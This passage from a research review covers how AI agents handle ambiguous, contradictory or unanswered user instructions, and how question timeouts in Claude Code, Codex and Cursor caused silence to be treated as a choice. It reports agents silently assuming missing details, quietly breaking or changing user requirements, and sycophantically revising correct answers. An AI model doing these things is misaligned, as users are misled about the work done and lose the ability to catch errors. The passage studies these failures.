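The score is the weighted share of the original requirements that the finished site meets. Across nine models, the average score was 44% with the rambling user, 32% with the contradictory user, 32% with a user who spoke in metaphors, and 23% with the minimal user. The researchers conclude that missing information hurts agents' performance more than noise does.

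The test almost guarantees that ranking, since an agent can't choose the right shade of red if nobody has mentioned red and it doesn't ask. The agents' reluctance to ask is more informative. Seven of the nine models asked fewer than 0.2 questions per website, and Qwen3.6-Plus, which had the highest overall score, asked roughly one question per hundred websites. GPT-4.1-mini asked the most, at 0.94 per website, but came seventh of nine, probably because it was worse at building the websites.

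The agents often added things instead. On 62% of its websites, Qwen3.6-Plus built something that wasn't in the original description. The researchers count this as hallucination, and some of it surely is. But someone who asks only for "a recycling game website" has left nearly all the design to the agent, and even a sensible default would be counted as hallucination. A fairer test would check whether the agent told the user which parts it had made up.

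Asking once wasn't always enough either. In one run with the minimal user, the agent asked a useful question at the start, built a basic sorting game, confirmed that it worked and submitted it. It never found out about the leaderboard, the rewards or the colours.

The set-up probably explains why the models in ClarifyMT-Bench ask so much more. On every turn, the model chooses between asking and answering, and asking carries no penalty. An agent building a website can always write more code instead, and each question uses up one of its 15 to 25 turns.

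The newest study, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Luna, two DeepSeek V4 models and GLM-5.3 on 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio or reporting on access logs. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that manage what a model sees and carry out its tool calls. The study compared the full instruction with versions in which the goal, the context (for example, which data source to trust) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

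| Instruction | Finished the task | Finished and kept to the constraints | Estimate if the user had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

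Agents got no reply when they asked a question, so some runs went unfinished because the agent sensibly stopped to ask. The last column adjusts for this by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked with that agent's average result with the full instruction. This adjustment is generous because it assumes that one question would recover all the missing information. Even so, every estimate is below half the success rate with the full instruction, because in most runs the agent never asked.

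The estimates are also weak evidence that agents notice a missing goal more readily than a vague one, perhaps because a vague answer is easier to mistake for a complete one. Gains of this size imply that agents asked in roughly 30% of runs when the goal was missing, but probably in only about 10% when it was ambiguous.

Agents used about 70% more tokens when the context was ambiguous than when they had the full instruction. Huang, Li and colleagues think the agents may have used the extra tokens to find and compare possible data sources. If so, these agents tried to look up the answer but often failed.

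Missing constraints are the most worrying case for a user, because the work looks finished and the user would have no reason to check how the agent did it. When the researchers removed rules from the instruction, such as a ban on opening certain files, the agents completed slightly more tasks than with the full instruction, but every completed run broke a removed rule. It seems harsh to fail an agent for breaking a rule it was never given.

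How often an agent asks also depends on the harness, the software around the model. In three of the four harnesses, the five models asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with a faulty instruction. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so a developer may be able to make an agent ask more often without changing the model.

### When the details arrive one at a time

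Users often supply the missing details later, a few at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models cope with this. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, starting with the overall request. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving simple maths problems.

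In one example, a boy named Jay wants to know how long it will take to have 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, which suggests three hours. The last piece of information is that two melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answered before receiving it has to abandon its earlier answer.

All 15 models did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several turns, losing an average of 39% of their score. When the same pieces arrived in a single message, the models kept 95% of their score. So the pieces contained enough information, and the models did worse because they received them over several turns.

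Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores on the same instruction) fell by 16% on average, but the gap between its good runs and its bad ones (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

Laban and colleagues examined the conversations and found that models tended to propose a full solution early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then keep that solution as new details came in. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the other models. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. A model could then confuse what it had assumed with what the user had said.

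Real conversations could be harder than these, since the simulated user always supplied everything in the end and never went off on tangents, or easier, since few people would spread a request over so many messages. The models tested are also from mid-2025 or earlier. The AM-Bench results show that much newer models still act on incomplete instructions, but that test never supplies the missing details, so it can't show whether those models recover better once they have them.

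Repeating the user's information helped. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the complete instruction and 59% when it was split across messages. The split score rose to 77% when the user restated everything in one final message, and to 65% when each message repeated all the earlier ones. The final restatement worked better, but a system can't normally predict which of the user's messages will be the last. An agent that takes actions can detect when it is about to do something it can't undo, and could review everything the user has said at that point, though Laban and colleagues didn't test this.

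## What do agents do when a user contradicts an earlier answer?

A user who contradicts an earlier answer may have made a mistake just now, may be correcting an earlier one, or may have changed their mind. Suppose the Lisbon traveller asks for a flight and a hotel room for 14 March, and later writes that the room should start on the 15th. If "15" is a typing error, the agent should keep the 14th. If "14" was the error, her flight is probably on the wrong day too. If she has changed her mind about the room, perhaps because she can stay with a friend the first night, the flight is still right and only the hotel booking should change.

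For contradictory users, ClarifyMT-Bench measures whether a model asks another question, but not which of the two statements the model follows.

### When should the latest instruction win?

A simple policy is to follow whatever the user said last. To see when this works, suppose there are two options and the user's first answer was right when they gave it. Before they speak again, they change their mind with probability *c*. When they do speak, they slip and name the wrong option with probability *s*. They can then contradict their first answer in two ways:

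- They changed their mind and said so correctly, which has probability *c* × (1 − *s*).
- They still want the first option but slipped, which has probability (1 − *c*) × *s*.

The chance that the later statement is right is therefore:

*c*(1 − *s*) / [*c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)*s*]

This is more than one half exactly when *c* is larger than *s*. If users change their minds 20% of the time and slip 5% of the time, the two probabilities are 0.19 and 0.04, so the later statement is right about 83% of the time. If they slip 20% of the time, both probabilities are 0.16 and the later statement is right 50% of the time. The agent then has no reason to prefer either statement and should ask the user.

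Asking can be worthwhile even at 83%. A user who makes mistakes 5% of the time would answer a direct question correctly 95% of the time, a gain of 12 percentage points before accounting for the burden of asking.

Comparing *c* with *s* assumes that the first answer was right, which is reasonable if the user has confirmed it or approved work based on it. Otherwise, the first answer may also have been a slip. If both options were equally likely at the start, an early slip that the user has now corrected is as likely as a late slip, so the two cancel out. This leaves *c*(1 − *s*)² in favour of the later statement and *cs*² in favour of the earlier one, so the later statement is the better guide whenever users slip less than half the time. In the two examples above, it is right 85% and 65% of the time.

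An agent needs different values of *c* for different kinds of information, because people reconsider their budgets but their date of birth stays the same. If a user gives two dates of birth, *c* is zero and the later date is no more credible than the earlier one, so the agent should check its records or ask. Timing also matters. A message sent ten seconds after the first probably fixes a typing error, while one sent the next day is more likely to reflect a change of mind.

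When a user disputes a fact that the agent can check, the agent shouldn't automatically accept the correction. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models often drop a correct answer after a brief challenge, although the user may also have found a real flaw. In the paper's method, the agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply, so that it can compare the challenge with that record.

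### When the old interpretation stays in the work

Once the agent knows which statement to follow, it still has to remove the effects of the other one. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, studied how well models do this. In their opening example, a user wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes this is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers meeting to work out why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo keeps its boardroom tone and plays down what went wrong.

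The researchers, who work at Meta, call this contamination. An answer is contaminated if it keeps words, ideas or structure from an interpretation that the user has since ruled out. Ideally, the user's explanation would cut the probability of a board meeting to about zero. The researchers' diagnosis is that models act as if they were already certain before the user has settled the question, and the clarification then fails to dislodge the early guess. They can't observe such probabilities directly, so they infer them from the finished answer. Their formula for the contamination of an answer is:

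max(0, support for the old interpretation − support for the new one)

Taken literally, this would score the memo 0 if it suited the engineers better than the board. In the experiments, a language model checked for any traces of the old interpretation, which is closer to the definition in words.

Lin and colleagues used 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding, plus 50 written by hand. They tested two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Pro judged all the answers. In one experiment, they gave the models the same information in different orders:

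| Order | Success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Pro scores 7 points lower and Flash 10 points lower when the ambiguous request comes before the clarification than when it comes after. A simple preference for recent text should have had the opposite effect, because it would favor the order that puts the clarification last. Pro also met the explicit constraints about 74% of the time in every order, so it seems to have processed the later instructions and failed in some other way. But the researchers acknowledge that contamination didn't consistently rise with the failures, so these results don't show that the old interpretation caused the failures.

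Contamination was worst in code, averaging 0.256 when the ambiguous request came first, compared with 0.141 in planning and 0.125 in writing. Lin and colleagues argue that early assumptions become part of a program's structure. A wrong guess about what a function should accept also affects the code that calls it and the data it stores, whereas a writer can often fix the tone of a memo one sentence at a time. The success rate was also lowest in code, at 24% compared with 69% in writing, although the coding tasks may have been harder.

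An agent's acknowledgement of a correction is weak evidence that the agent has acted on it. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged corrections 93.5% of the time but revised their work only 86.4% of the time. In writing tasks, they revised their work more often than they acknowledged corrections.

Contamination can explain only some of the failures. When the models worked from the plain dialogue, contamination averaged 0.177 and only 1.2% of answers scored 2 or more. If the judge gave whole-number scores, at most about 18% of answers were contaminated at all, while 57% failed the task. Even if all of those contaminated answers failed, contamination would account for less than a third of the failures.

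### Why summaries and reasoning don't fix it

The usual ways to help a model keep track of a conversation didn't reduce contamination:

| What the model used | Success | Average contamination |
|---|---|---|
| The plain dialogue | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| A summary of the dialogue | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 |
| A record of one current interpretation | 44.6% | 0.295 |

A summary can present a guess as a fact, such as "The user wants a memo for the board" when the user never said so. Lin and colleagues found that 62.5% of summaries made an open question look settled. Yet summaries also gave the highest success rate in the table, which is another sign that contamination and failure are partly separate problems.

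Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to either figure. The models committed to the wrong interpretation in only 7.5% of their written reasoning, so they rarely had an explicit mistake to notice and fix. The researchers suggest that the extra analysis may distract the models from the task.

Asking the model to list several interpretations raised average contamination to 1.029, though the judge may have counted the lists as traces. Going from one interpretation to five raised Pro's success rate from 4.7% to 19.1% but lowered Flash's from 22.6% to 5.0%. Listing possibilities apparently helps little unless the model also removes those the user has ruled out.

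Memory that lasts between conversations can have a similar problem. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on a case in which an employee's promotion to administrator had been reversed. It reports that both products kept storing the promotion as a fact unless the correction came in the same session.

### Rebuilding instead of patching

Rollback means discarding work or conclusions that rested on an interpretation since withdrawn. Lin and colleagues sketch a procedure that combines rollback with asking early:

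1. While the request is ambiguous, the agent keeps track of the possible interpretations and of any open details that would noticeably change the result.
2. It asks about those details before it starts the work.
3. When the user answers, it deletes every interpretation that the answer rules out.
4. It produces the result afresh from what is left, without editing the old draft.

They tested parts of this procedure with prompts. In the rollback test, after the clarification, they told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and average contamination fell from 0.100 to zero.

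Another test compared four ways of responding to an ambiguous request:

| Policy | Committed to a wrong interpretation | Average contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two phases: settle the ambiguity, then write afresh | 0% | 0.00 |

A model that asks first avoids a wrong commitment almost by definition, because it hasn't answered yet. Comparing the last two rows is more useful. Some contamination remained when the model only asked, but none remained when the question was settled and the model then wrote from the clarified request.

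These tests are too small to establish much. The rollback test seems to have had about 40 trials per condition, judging by its percentages and the total of 200 trials for all the supplementary tests. That would mean 7 successes without rollback and 11 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Assuming whole-number scores, the drop in contamination comes from between two and four answers. The four-policy comparison seems to have had only about ten trials per policy. Lin and colleagues call these tests checks on the mechanism and don't claim that a prompt solves the problem.

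Rollback can also discard the version the user wanted. If the later statement has an 83% chance of being right, this happens in about one rollback in six. An agent could reduce this risk by keeping the old draft until the user confirms the new one. Deleting a draft doesn't undo a booking or an email, so redirecting work already under way takes more than deleting drafts.

The judge is another weakness. Pro graded both its own answers and Flash's. It didn't obviously favour itself, since it gave Flash higher success rates in all three orders, but it might overlook the same leftovers when judging that it left in when writing. *AFVE-Bench* (Chu, 2026) instead used human raters, who weren't told which of 11 models had written each answer. The models had to revise documents such as a guide to logging in, replacing one approach with another without mentioning the first. Of the 2,388 answers that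 fully adopted the new approach, 20% still showed the old one, usually by contrasting the two.

The rate was almost the same, at 19%, in matched dialogues where the old approach appeared only in the background material and the user had never asked for it. This suggests that models mention the old approach largely because it is in the text, whether or not they had worked from it before. An unwanted comparison is also a milder fault than a program built for the wrong purpose.

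### Do newer models let go?

Lin and colleagues' tasks mostly test whether a model can recover from its own guess. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the user changes a stated requirement. Its 414 tasks cover maths, programming, databases and tool use, with the details spread over several messages. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, for $300 in total. The user then suggests two bags, and either accepts the change, making the answer $150, or drops it.

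| What the user did partway through | Average accuracy, eight models |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.4% |
| Asked two questions about the detail | 51.0% |
| Suggested a change and accepted it | 49.9% |
| Suggested a change and rejected it | 47.4% |

Accuracy falls by 5.6 points after an accepted change and by 8.1 points after a rejected one. But two harmless questions lower it by 4.4 points, so most of the loss after an accepted change seems to come from the longer conversation. The change itself accounts for about 1 point of the loss when it is accepted and nearly 4 when it is rejected.

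"The latest instruction wins" has to refer to the user's latest decision, because models often seem to treat a mere suggestion as an instruction. When a model solved a task without a suggestion but failed it after the user made and then rejected one, 60% of the wrong answers contained the rejected value. After an accepted change, 31% of the new errors contained the old value. The check counted any mention of the value, even in a comment, so it doesn't prove that the value caused the error. With four models, suggesting and rejecting four changes in a row lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 8 points for the same number of rounds of harmless questions.

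Some recent models cope well with accepted changes. Across all four kinds of task combined, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 61% without a change, 62% after an accepted change and 58% after a rejected one. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 63%, 60% and 54% respectively.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also found small losses when users revised two details. GPT-5.5's score fell from 99% to 97% in maths, from 80% to 77% on database queries and from 65% to 61% on web research. On 50 programming tasks, its score rose from 86% to 90%, while the older GPT-5.1's fell from 72% to 62%. These revisions replaced one clearly stated value with another. The models that Lin and colleagues tested may have had more trouble because a wrong idea of who a memo is for can affect every paragraph, though those models were also older.

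Smaller models have more difficulty dropping a request that the user has withdrawn. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) had users ask a coding model to add several extra helper functions to a program, then withdraw one of these requests. When unrelated messages came between the requests and the withdrawal, Qwen3-8B still wrote the unwanted function in 1% of programs when the user had first asked for two functions, 24% with five and 40% with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never did so in about 600 programs each.

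Zhu removed the problem by rewriting the conversation as a single request that contained only the requirements still in force, but the checking program then couldn't read 6% of the outputs, up from 0.2%. Adding a one-sentence note that the user had withdrawn the rule helped less, reducing the share of programs with unwanted functions from 13.5% to 8.7%.

Reminding a model of withdrawn rules can also make it follow them more often. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on rules about formatting and wording, and it followed 13% of the rules that the user had withdrawn. It followed 38% when they gave it a list that included those rules under the heading "do not follow", and 15% when the list contained only the current rules.

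*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) suggests a possible cause. It found that small models acting as agents were more likely to repeat a failed tool call once the call and its error message were in the transcript. They repeated it word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before, and most of the effect came from the call itself being there. A withdrawn rule might have the same effect, with the model copying the rule and giving too little weight to the words "do not follow".

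All this favours giving the model a clean statement of what the user wants now, but that statement has to be correct. When Varshney and Yadav asked Llama-3.1-8B to keep its own list of current and withdrawn rules, the list was right 0.3% of the time, and the model followed more of the withdrawn rules than it did without the list.

*Repair as Representational Work* (2026) proposes a more cautious record, based partly on cases in which an AI coding tool undid a correction that its user had already confirmed. A requirement enters the record only when the user confirms that the work meets it, and the system alerts the user if later work breaks it. An agent could also use this record to identify which earlier answers it can treat as right when it compares *c* with *s*.

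### When nobody points out the mistake

In these tests, the user says openly that something has changed. Users don't usually announce a mistake, and the agent can detect it only by noticing that the false answer conflicts with the others. *AMIGO* (Wang and Mahjoubfar, 2026) tests this with a guessing game. A simulated user secretly picks one dress from a gallery of similar ones, and the model can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about details such as the neckline or the seams.

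The researchers started from games in which the model had found the right dress and the answers supported its choice. They flipped one yes or no at random, kept everything before it and let the model continue from there. They repeated this five times and counted how often the model still found the dress, averaging over five levels of similarity between the dresses:

| Model | Still found the right dress |
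|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 37.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 33.8% |
| Step3-VL 10B | 29.9% |

The largest model ranked third, and reasoning didn't help in the one comparison available. When the dresses were most similar, Gemma 4 31B recovered 50.0% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 54.5% with it off.

Some of these failures may not be due to the false answer, since a model replaying the same game without one wouldn't win every time either. The percentages also cover only games that the model had first won without a false answer. For Step3-VL, that was about 1% of its games with the largest galleries, or roughly ten games, so its average is especially uncertain.

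An agent that asks as few questions as possible can be misled by a single false answer. Four yes-or-no questions can pick out one dress from sixteen if each answer halves the number left. If one answer is false, the four answers lead to the wrong dress without ever conflicting. To allow for one false answer among *k* questions, the agent has to distinguish *k* + 1 cases for each dress, because either every answer is true or one of the *k* answers is false. There are 2^*k* possible sequences of answers, so 2^*k* must be at least 16 × (*k* + 1). The smallest *k* that works is seven, so allowing for one false answer takes three extra questions.

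In the games it won cleanly, Gemma 4 31B averaged six or seven turns, with galleries that averaged between 7 and 26 dresses. So few turns leave little room for checking answers, although the limit of 20 allowed many more questions. The rules also forbid asking about the possible values of one detail one by one, so a model that doubts an answer about the neckline has to test it indirectly, by asking about other features of the dresses that the answer ruled out.

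## What should an agent do when the user stops answering?

When a user stops answering, the agent must decide how long to delay the work. It has no new information, not even a contradictory answer that it could compare with an earlier one.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a shop's customer records to a new database, then goes out. The agent asks whether to include accounts that nobody has used for five years. If no reply comes, it has five options:

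- It can wait.
- It can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as moving the active accounts.
- It can assume an answer and say so, for example by leaving the old accounts out and putting that at the top of its report.
- It can save its state, shut down and resume when the answer arrives.
- It can stop for good and report how far it got.

Many models keep asking questions even when a user tells them to decide. A user who stops answering hasn't given them that permission and may not have seen the question. Benchmarks generally leave out users who stop answering, so much of the evidence comes from coding agents in everyday use.

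### When is it worth waiting?

An agent should act on its best guess when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm of the error, is smaller than the harm of waiting. The harm of an error is how much worse off it leaves the user than a right choice would, including the time spent undoing the damage and repeating the work.

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the developer wants to leave the old accounts out, and waiting for an answer would waste the three hours the developer is away. If a wrong guess would waste one hour, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. If a wrong guess would waste 40 hours, the expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8 hours, so the agent should wait. Waiting and going ahead have the same expected loss when a wrong guess would waste 3 / 0.2 = 15 hours. In the 40-hour case, the agent would have to be more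 than 92.5% sure before going ahead.

If the agent can spend two of the three hours on work that doesn't depend on the answer, it loses only one hour by waiting, and the break-even point falls from 15 hours to 5. So an agent with other work to do should guess less often.

If the agent states its assumption, the user can catch a mistake while it is still easy to fix. A developer who reads that same afternoon that the agent left out the old accounts can copy them across in an hour. If the developer finds out a month later, after wiping the old database, piecing the accounts together from backups may take a week.

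If the user can throw the work away, guessing is nearly always better than waiting. When the agent writes a draft on a wrong guess and the developer rejects it, the developer loses the same three hours as if the agent had waited. A guess with a 50% chance of being right therefore has an expected loss of 1.5 hours, plus the expense of running the agent and the effort of reading the draft. But after a rejection the agent has to start afresh, and Lin and colleagues found that models sometimes keep traces of an interpretation they should have dropped.

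Sometimes the agent has to decide before the user replies. The agent booking the Lisbon trip has until midnight, and it is 50% sure that the traveller would pay €400 more for better seats. Suppose those seats are worth €500 to her if she wants them, and nothing extra if she doesn't. Buying them by mistake loses €400, and missing them by mistake loses €100, so the expected loss is €200 if the agent buys them and €50 if it doesn't. It should buy them only if it is more than 80% sure that she wants them. If the cheap fare will probably be the same in the morning, the agent doesn't need to book anything tonight.

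An agent rarely knows when the user will be back, but it can estimate the wait from how long the user has been silent. Suppose half of users are at their desks when a question appears and 80% of those reply within a minute, while the other half are away for three hours. After a minute without a reply, the chance that the user is away is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83%, and the expected wait is about two and a half hours. Going ahead then makes sense if an error would waste one hour, but not if it would waste 40. A fixed timer accounts roughly for the wait but not for what the question is about.

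### Coding agents that stopped waiting

Claude Code asks users multiple-choice questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion. For about two days in July 2026, it waited only 60 seconds for an answer. Version 2.1.198, released on 1 July, had a timer, and when it ran out, the model received a message that the user might be away and that it should use its best judgement. These details come from nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), which summarises an analysis of the program by the developer Olaf Alders.

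Anthropic (2026) didn't mention the timer in its changelog on 1 July. On 3 July it announced there that question dialogs would no longer continue by default and that users could opt into a timeout. The release notes for version 2.1.200 include the same announcement.

Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who built the question tool, explained the change on the forum Hacker News. Users had complained that questions unexpectedly blocked long jobs, and colleagues who tried the timer had liked it. He apologised and wrote that the timer should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog.

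The complaint was fair. In the same discussion, a user described leaving Claude to work for hours and returning to find that it had asked a question early on and done little since. An agent that stops to wait for an answer ten minutes into an eight-hour night loses seven hours and 50 minutes of work. Three such questions, one after another, could take up most of three nights.

Under the waiting rule, whether the timer was sensible depends on what the questions were about. A guess that is 80% likely to be right is good enough for naming a file, but not for deciding whether to publish to a test site or the live one. Thariq hadn't intended the tool as a safety gate but acknowledged that some users treated it as one. According to nocode.tech, the timer didn't apply to permission prompts, in which Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. But some developers switch those prompts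 off or approve a command in advance, and then a question may be the last chance to stop a mistake.

The timer survives as an optional setting. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, reports that the default is "never" and that users can choose a limit such as 60 seconds or five minutes. The limit takes effect only from a user's own settings, so a shared project can't impose a timer on everyone who works on it. When time runs out, the dialog accepts whichever option is selected. If so, the setting may be worse than the original timer in one respect, because an automatically accepted option could look like the user's own choice, whereas in July the model received a message that nobody had answered.

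Anthropic made several other changes in 2026 that affect what happens when nobody is at the keyboard:

| Date | Change in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| 20 March | Users can have permission prompts forwarded to their phones |
| 22 June | Background agents show permission prompts in the main session; previously the program refused these requests automatically |
| 1 July | Background sessions can alert the user when they need input |
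| 1 July | Some background agents that finish coding in a separate copy of the project submit a draft for review instead of stopping to ask |
| 6 November | Users can have the program refuse any action that would wait for permission, so that the agent carries on without it |

Phone prompts and alerts shorten the wait, and drafting in a separate copy limits the damage from an error. The November setting treats an absent user as having said no. This could leave a task unfinished, but it prevents the agent from taking silence as permission.

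Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reportedly had a similar timer. According to *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026), a question can carry an optional time limit, after which the program that displays it may resolve it without the user. The guide covers a 60-second countdown in Plan mode, where the agent plans before it acts, and reports that a request for a setting to turn the countdown off was still open on 31 July. One Hacker News user claimed that OpenAI had refused to add the setting.

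Mercer suggests instructing Codex never to set a time limit, and adding a small script that deletes the limit before the question appears. The script is more reliable, since a model may not follow the instruction every time.

### When silence looks like a choice

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a more serious fault, because its model couldn't distinguish an unanswered question from one the user had chosen to skip. In April 2026, a user named Baillie reported in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* that unanswered questions eventually returned the text "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have," which the model also received when someone deliberately pressed "Skip". In eight tests with questions left open, the false skip came after 18 minutes to 3 hours 17 minutes. On an earlier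 night it had come after 44 seconds, and it once arrived while Baillie was typing an answer.

Cursor's staff confirmed the fault and traced it to the connection between the editor and the company's servers. When the connection was idle for too long, it dropped, and the open question returned an empty result. The program then converted this into the text for a skipped question.

The model's next step was reasonable given the input it had received. Another user in the thread came back to find that the agent had noted the skip, used default choices and changed files. The questions were still on the screen, as if the user could still answer them.

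In June, a second report, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, described custom answers disappearing as the user typed them. Answers sent after the timeout had no effect, and the chat stayed stuck until the user pressed "Stop". A staff member replied that recent versions no longer skipped questions on a timer. The user then left three questions open on the latest version, and all three timed out.

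Staff later told Baillie that from version 3.10 a question stays open even if the connection drops. Baillie had suggested a separate message for timeouts, but they didn't add one because they had removed the case where a question could be skipped without the user. A separate message would still be a useful safeguard, since any future fault that produced the same text would again look like the user's decision. OpenClaw, another agent program, returns a failed tool call when a call times out, which a model is unlikely to mistake for an answer.

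Unfinished answers caused problems in both Cursor and Claude Code. Cursor discarded what the user had typed. According to nocode.tech, Claude Code's July timer submitted an incomplete answer if the user had answered only part of a question, and the model guessed the rest. In both cases, the user had shown that they were there and meant to answer, so a program could stop the timer and keep the draft once a user starts answering.

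Claude Code's timer was also hard to notice. The countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so for the first 40 seconds the question appeared to have no time limit. Someone running several agents at once could easily miss the countdown.

The user may have had no simple way to find out afterwards what the agent had assumed. The July message, as nocode.tech quotes it, told the model to proceed but not to report its assumptions. Baillie found that each new set of questions in Cursor removed the previous one from the chat history, so a user who came back after two sets would see only the second.

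### Asking without stopping work

Many questions don't need to stop the whole job. In September 2026, OpenAI added a second question tool to test versions of Codex, which Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4*, describes from the published code changes. It works like this:

1. The agent sends one or more questions, each with suggested answers if it has any.
2. The tool confirms at once that it has accepted the questions, so the agent can keep working.
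3. The user answers at any time, and the answer reaches the agent as a later message.

In Vaughan's example, a developer asks Codex to reorganise the login code and update its documentation. Codex asks whether the documentation is for colleagues or the public, and starts on the code while it waits. The answer arrives before it has to write the documentation.

The older tool, which stops work until the user replies, is still available for decisions that the next step depends on, such as confirming a deletion. The model chooses which tool to use. If it wrongly decides that an answer can wait, it may continue past the point where it needed one, and Vaughan doesn't report how often this happens. Only the main agent can use the new tool, so subagents working on part of the job can't ask the user questions this way.

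The next series of test versions fixed several of the faults that Cursor's users had reported. Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes how open questions collapse into a counter, and the user can move between them, answer some and skip others. The program keeps half-written answers if the connection is lost, and blocks submission while the conversation is unavailable. New questions still show a countdown, but it disappears once the user opens the question or starts typing. Vaughan doesn't explain what happens if it runs out. The feature had reached a numbered release by 29 October, judging by the notes for version 0.166.0 in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

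Some sessions, such as automated runs on a server, have no screen where a question could appear. OpenAI changed its instructions to GPT-6 Astra so that the model checks whether the new tool for asking questions is available before relying on it. Otherwise the model could treat a question as asked when nobody would ever see it.

If the agent has nothing useful left to do, it can save its work and shut down. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a question in Claude Code can stay open indefinitely while the agent is paused. If the user may take longer to answer than the program can reasonably keep running, the developer can return a "defer" decision, which makes the program exit and lets it resume the saved session later. The newsletter Claude Code Cheat Sheet (2026) dates this option to version 2.1.89, at the start of April.

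Codex has similar features. OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* describes how the server can pause the agent's turn until a reply arrives, and OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents a command that reopens a stored conversation. From 31 October, the desktop app let users choose whether to resume a chat interrupted by a crash or keep it paused. The release notes of 10 November announced that the app would automatically resume eligible chats that had been active in the past 24 hours.

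A saved session preserves the conversation, but the situation outside it can change. By the next morning, a colleague may have edited the same files, or the airline may have sold the seats. An agent that resumes after a long break should check for such changes before it acts on an answer, and checking matters more the longer the break.

### Do agents say what they assumed?

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks and recorded whether the models stated their assumptions or made them silently.

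GPT-5.6 Sol played the user. It answered the agent's questions from a set of private facts, then accepted the result, asked for changes or left without accepting it. Another language model read each transcript without being told which agent had produced it, and labelled it for 23 habits, including whether the agent asked questions before its first answer, afterwards, at both points or never.

The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions. The Qwen models and Google's models more often filled in missing information without asking or telling the user. Someone who relies on public transport could then book a room based on a travel plan and learn only afterwards that the plan assumes they have a car.

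The same difference appeared when the user's requirements conflicted. GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative, again with exceptions among the smaller ones. Qwen models, and especially Google models, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. However, a model's family only roughly predicts its behavior, since Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved quite differently.

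Besides stating its assumption, an agent can avoid a bad silent one by covering several possibilities in its answer. When a parent asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking. If the parent had left without replying, GPT's answer would have been more useful.

The labels seem fairly reliable. The labelling model agreed with the majority view of three people in 84% of 364 judgements, and the models' profiles were still recognisable when Song and colleagues built them from separate sets of tasks. But the simulated user was available to answer questions, so the results show how agents treat missing information, not how they treat a user who doesn't reply. Asking and getting no answer could make an agent either more or less careful to state its guess.

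Telling an agent to state its assumptions may not make it do so. When Song and colleagues told agents to adopt particular habits, some habits changed easily and others hardly at all. Asking a model what it usually does is also a poor substitute for testing it, because the models' self-descriptions matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the habits.

### Users who look in now and then

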